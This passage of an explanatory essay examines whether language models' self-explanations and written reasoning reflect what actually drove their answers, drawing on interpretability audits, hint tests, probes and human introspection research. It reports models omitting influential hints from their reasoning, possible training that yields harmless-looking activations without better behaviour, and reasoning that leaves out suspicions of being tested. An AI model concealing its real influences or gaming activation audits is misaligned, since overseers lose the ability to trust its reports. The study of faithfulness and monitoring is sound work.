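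The NLA did less well at explaining why an answer was wrong. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. They then tried to tell from the NLA's descriptions whether the mark had caused Qwen's mistake or Qwen would have made it anyway. Neither their improvements to the NLA nor training beyond the first 100 rounds helped. The blogger jaisood likewise reports in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* that an NLA can describe an influence but doesn't reveal whether it changed the outcome. Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. An auditor can still remove the mark and ask again, which is how Bazzani and Mossing determined whether it had caused the mistake.

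To reduce false claims, the researchers added a short final stage of training in which Opus 4.8 compared the descriptions with the text and with likely continuations of it. This stage rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. The checkable claims became substantially more accurate, but the NLA got worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had planted in the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided mistakes by giving vague descriptions. For example, it described the event with the Cornell gift cards as an "academic event or presentation announcement" at a "likely university setting".

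This doesn't settle the objection about hidden intentions, because Opus 4.8 could check only claims about the text. It was instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state. The NLA's claims of that kind may have become more truthful as a side effect, but a reader might also trust them more just because the rest of the description is now accurate.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that if a developer rewarded the model under audit for having activations with harmless descriptions, the model could learn to produce such activations without behaving any better. So far, researchers have trained the NLA but not the model under audit. Gurnee and colleagues have shown that training a model can change what their lens picks up. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and words such as "honest"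 and "integrity" then appeared in its J-space even when nobody interrupted. Its behaviour improved too, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. Rewarding harmless descriptions alone would not ensure better behaviour, so the commentary advises companies that buy a model to ask whether its developer has used these readings in training.

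## How far do stated reasons differ from actual ones?

An easier way to find out why a language model gave an answer is to ask it. The builders of expert systems likewise started by asking doctors how they reached their diagnoses, and wrote down the replies as rules. This method works only to the extent that the doctor or the model can report what influenced the decision.

### The stockings and the job applicant

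Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't identify the actual reasons for their choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by picked the pair they thought was the best quality from a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave the pair's position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when asked directly.

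Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, rather than by looking back at how they made it, and position isn't a plausible reason for liking a stocking. If they are right, people who were never in the situation should give much the same explanations.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five facts between readers: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the reader expected to meet. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how the facts had affected her ratings. The researchers worked out the real effects by comparing the ratings of readers who had received different files. A separate group,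 the observers, saw no file and guessed how each fact would affect their own ratings.

These are the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everybody knows credentials ought to count. But the observers were just as accurate (0.98), so the readers didn't need special insight into their own minds. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose a stricter test of self-knowledge, in which a person's report has to be more accurate than an observer's guess.

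Critics objected that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. Each correlation in the table also rests on only five facts, so a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. "No insight" is therefore a much stronger conclusion than the data allow. Nisbett and Wilson concede that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

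There is also a dispute about what the shoppers were reporting. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study mistake what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper might be right that the last pair felt smoothest to her but have no way of knowing that it felt smoothest because it came last. Her report would then describe her judgement correctly but leave out its cause, which an auditor would still want to know.

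### The weights that experts say they use

Researchers can make a similar comparison with experts. Surveys of why doctors prescribe a drug assume that the doctors know, and Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, designed a study to check this for drugs that lower cholesterol. They had 35 general practitioners from the Plymouth area rate 130 imaginary patients, who differed on 13 cues such as cholesterol level and other risk factors for heart disease. The usual way to infer a doctor's policy from ratings like these is regression, which finds the weights that best fit

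rating = w₁ × cue 1 + w₂ × cue 2 + … + w₁₃ × cue 13

Suppose a doctor says that cholesterol and a family history of heart disease matter equally to her, but high cholesterol raises her rating by 20 points on average and family history raises it by 4. She is giving cholesterol five times as much weight in her decisions.

A 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein covered studies of this kind, mostly on clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Nisbett and Wilson report that the review concluded the experts had poor insight into their own policies, and that every study that allowed the comparison had found "serious discrepancies" between stated and inferred weights. Some of the discrepancy may come from the method, because the formula adds up the cues separately, whereas a doctor may care about smoking only when cholesterol is high.

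Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all of these studies found at least some agreement, which they had hardly seen anywhere else. They attributed it to training, since clinical psychologists learn explicitly how much each test score should count and can recite those weights without observing themselves. Nisbett and Wilson suggest checking this by asking a stockbroker what weights the stockbroker next door uses. If his answer predicts his own decisions as well as his description of his own weights does, that description shows no self-knowledge.

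An expert system's rules can therefore describe exactly how the program decides but misdescribe how the person who wrote them does. Suppose the gardener who wrote Rule 12 sincerely believes that she diagnoses root rot from yellow leaves and wet soil, but she actually relies on a sour smell she hardly notices. The program applies Rule 12 and prints it as the explanation, so the explanation is faithful to the program. But the program will misdiagnose some ferns that she would get right, and when she reads the trace to find out why, she will see a rule she agrees with.

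This is harder to catch than the problem the MYCIN group had with physicians who could not justify their rules, because those physicians at least hesitated. To catch it, the designers would have to compare the program's diagnoses with hers on many plants. They could also train a neural network on her diagnoses. The network would learn to use the smell if somebody had recorded it, but then the designers would have no rules to read.

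### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model learns to do sums from examples and learns to explain sums from explanations people have written, so its explanation of a sum may not match the method it used.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found a case where they don't and described it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced which features in its activations led to the answer, 95. Two paths ran side by side:

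```
36 + 59  -> rough size of the sum: about 92 --+

+--> 95
6 and 9  -> the sum ends in 5 ----------------+
```

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

The explanation describes a correct way to add, so it predicts the model's answer whenever the model is right. But it would mislead someone investigating a mistake. If the rough estimate had been near 84, the model would presumably have answered 85, the same answer a person gets by forgetting to carry the 1. An auditor who believed the explanation would look for a fault in the carrying step, which the circuit does not have.

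### Reasoning models and hints

Claude gave that explanation after it had answered. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and that thinking might be more reliable than a later explanation. Similarly, some psychologists who distrust the explanations people give afterward still defend what people say aloud while they work on a problem.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, it did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for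 DeepSeek R1.

Both models date from early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, and the test is now hard to repeat on newer ones. Mayne and colleagues point out that hint tests only work if the hints change a model's answers, which happens less and less with newer models. They call this the vanishing signal problem, and it also affects tests that look for errors in the written reasoning. Later in 2025, Anthropic acknowledged in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

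A model that follows hints less often isn't necessarily more likely to mention them when it does. If a new model follows a hint in 5 cases out of 1,000 and mentions it in only one of those five, its explanations still omit the hint in the other four, but five cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Supplying the missing fact

Researchers can test some stated reasons directly. If a model's stated reason for rejecting an option is that some fact about the option is missing, they can add the fact and ask again.

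In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The "candidates" are answer options in a quiz, each with a short profile. One question was which of two films, *The Hole* or *Nootrukku Nooru*, had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and said it had ruled out a third film, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying that the director died in 2010, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence describing the film as a season of Chilean football, the model kept its original answer.

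In this case the stated reason seems to have mattered, but it was a bad reason because the question wasn't about *The Hole in the Wall*.

Over many questions the results are mixed. Rastogi counted the cases in which one edit made the model choose the edited option and the other edit did not:

| Comparison | Three models, four options | Same models, six options | Three other models, four options |
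|---|---|---|---|
| Only the missing fact worked / only the irrelevant sentence worked | 25 / 7 | 32 / 15 | 10 / 6 |
| Irrelevant sentence worked only on the rejected option / only on an option the model had not mentioned | 19 / 9 | 36 / 9 | 11 / 9 |

After a correction for running twelve tests, only 25 against 7 in the first row and 36 against 9 in the second are statistically significant. The first result supports the stated reasons, but the missing fact made the difference in only about one in fifteen of the nearly 400 questions in that run. The second is the strongest result in the study, but it has nothing to do with reasons. A pointless sentence was more likely to make the model choose an option if the model had just rejected that option. Rastogi suggests that the rejected option may be the model's second choice, so any disturbance there can change the model's answer.

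The added facts also read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences, and the evidence for the stated reasons is weaker among the pairs closest in fluency. About a third of the models' specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact the model had listed as missing.

The results were also sensitive to scoring errors. An early version of the scoring program recorded the rejected option as the chosen one in 17% of the responses where this could be checked. With that error, the study would have reported six clear results instead of four. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original decision. Asking again produces a new decision, and the added fact may have given the model a reason it didn't have before.

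### Whether to speak

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) compares a model's stated reasons with its activations. The model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. It should speak at about 13% of points, for one of five reasons, such as correcting a mistake or defining a term. It can write out its reasoning first or answer immediately.

To find out when the model makes up its mind, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the decision from the activations. They scored each probe by how often it ranks a case where the model speaks above one where it stays silent, so that guessing scores 0.5:

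| What the prediction uses | Score |
|---|---|
| The words of the conversation only | 0.63 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.66 |
| Activations three-quarters of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.98 |

At least on these short test conversations, the model does not seem to decide first and then write a justification. On full conversations, the early activations did reveal a little more than the words. The last score should be treated with some caution, because by the end of its reasoning the model has often more or less written down what it will do, and the probe may be detecting that.

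Better evidence comes from tampering with the reasoning. When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, 28% of the decisions changed, and when they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length, 40% changed. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the format, so the 28% doesn't prove that the second half matters. The content of the first half accounts for the gap of about 12 points, a modest but statistically clear difference.

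The stated reasons are harder to confirm. Mendi and Bent looked at 89 cases in which the reason the model gave differed from the one in the dataset, and checked which of the two a probe found in the activations:

| Point in time | Probe matched the dataset's reason | Probe matched the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 35% | 26% |
| After the reasoning | 20% | 40% |

The probe detects the stated reason only after the model has written it. By then the activations contain the explanation's text, so the probe may only be detecting that text. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model constructs its reason as it writes. If so, the reason could still be true, since the decision forms during the same stretch of writing, but the model isn't reporting something it had already worked out.

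The labels for the stated reasons are also unreliable, which limits how precisely they can be compared with the activations. GPT-5 sorted the reasons into the five types, and when two people sorted a sample of 120, they agreed with each other on only 38% of them.

Asking for reasons also changed the decisions. Without written reasoning, the model spoke up at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent; with reasoning, it did so at 23%. The reasoning version's explanations therefore don't show why the other version behaves as it does. Mendi and Bent got the best decisions from a version they had trained to answer directly, and its decision could be read from its activations before it wrote a word. Any reasons it was asked for afterwards would come too late to have affected that decision.

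They also tried to train the model to depend more on its own reasoning, by adding a reward when cutting the reasoning short changed a correct decision. After this training, the stated reasons matched the dataset 47% of the time instead of 38%, but the decisions did not depend any more on the content of the reasoning. Someone who judged the explanations by whether they gave the right reason would have seen an improvement in faithfulness that did not appear in the other tests.

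### The case for self-explanations

The largest and most favourable of these studies, by Mayne and colleagues, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their measure is how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's other answers. Five other language models served as the observers. The study used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, covering topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

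The explanations raised the observers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the largest possible gain. The result held when the researchers changed the observers, reworded the prompts, or used the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users.

A perfect score was impossible because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Qwen3-32B scored 36%, and the researchers estimate that even an observer who always knew its most likely answer would score 78%. Inconsistency therefore explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

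Mayne and colleagues also ran something close to the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They swapped each model's explanation for one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
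| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

(The gains are shares of the largest possible gain.)

In every model family, a model's own explanation was better than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems right, and it is more than Nisbett and Wilson found in people. But the other model's explanation still provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of what an observer learns from a self-explanation is what any competent model would have said about the case.

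Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the highest rate at 15%, while most of the leading commercial models had rates between 6% and 9%. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 responded similarly.

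The general pattern doesn't support the idea, suggested by that example, that models hide their biases. In the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the factors that matter most to the task. However, the moral dilemmas produced the least helpful explanations of the seven datasets, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes.

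### How both can be true

These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measured different things. An observer can predict a model's decisions if the explanation names the right factors, even if it describes the wrong procedure. For example, Claude's account of carrying the 1 would do well on a prediction test, even though it misdescribes the circuit that does the addition.

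The studies also look at different cases. Suppose a lender's model decides 1,000 applications. In 960 of them the decision depends on income and debts, and the model's explanations cite income and debts. In the other 40, the model follows a note in the file that a previous officer had approved the loan, and its explanations mention the note in 10. A hint test looks only at the 40 and reports that the model is honest 25% of the time. A prediction test compares applicants who differ in income or debts and finds that the explanations help. Both describe the same model correctly. (Nobody knows how often a real model is swayed by something like the note, because researchers plant the hints themselves.)

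Nisbett and Wilson's subjects were also accurate about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where the real influences were the ones anybody would expect, but inaccurate when the influence was odd, such as the position of a stocking. Language models learned to explain from people's explanations, so they may also mostly cite plausible causes. A plausible cause is usually the real one when a model assesses a patient's risk of diabetes, but usually not when its answer came from a hint.

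This makes self-explanations more useful for understanding a model's ordinary behaviour than for auditing it. A doctor can learn something about roughly what information a model uses by asking it. An auditor is usually looking for something like the note in the file, which the model's explanation is least likely to include.

### Relying on written reasoning for monitoring

Developers want to monitor models by reading their reasoning, and Anthropic's 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6 partly supports this. The model's written reasoning revealed some suspicions of being tested that descriptions of its activations missed, but omitted others that the descriptions picked up. A monitor can therefore learn a good deal from written reasoning, but can't assume that a model isn't considering something just because its reasoning doesn't mention it.

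Mayne and colleagues add that their measure is an average, which may not be enough where a single failure would be serious. Their models also had no obvious incentive to misreport how they judged a patient or an employee. They say it is an open question whether explanations that are fairly reliable under those conditions stay reliable when a model does have such an incentive.
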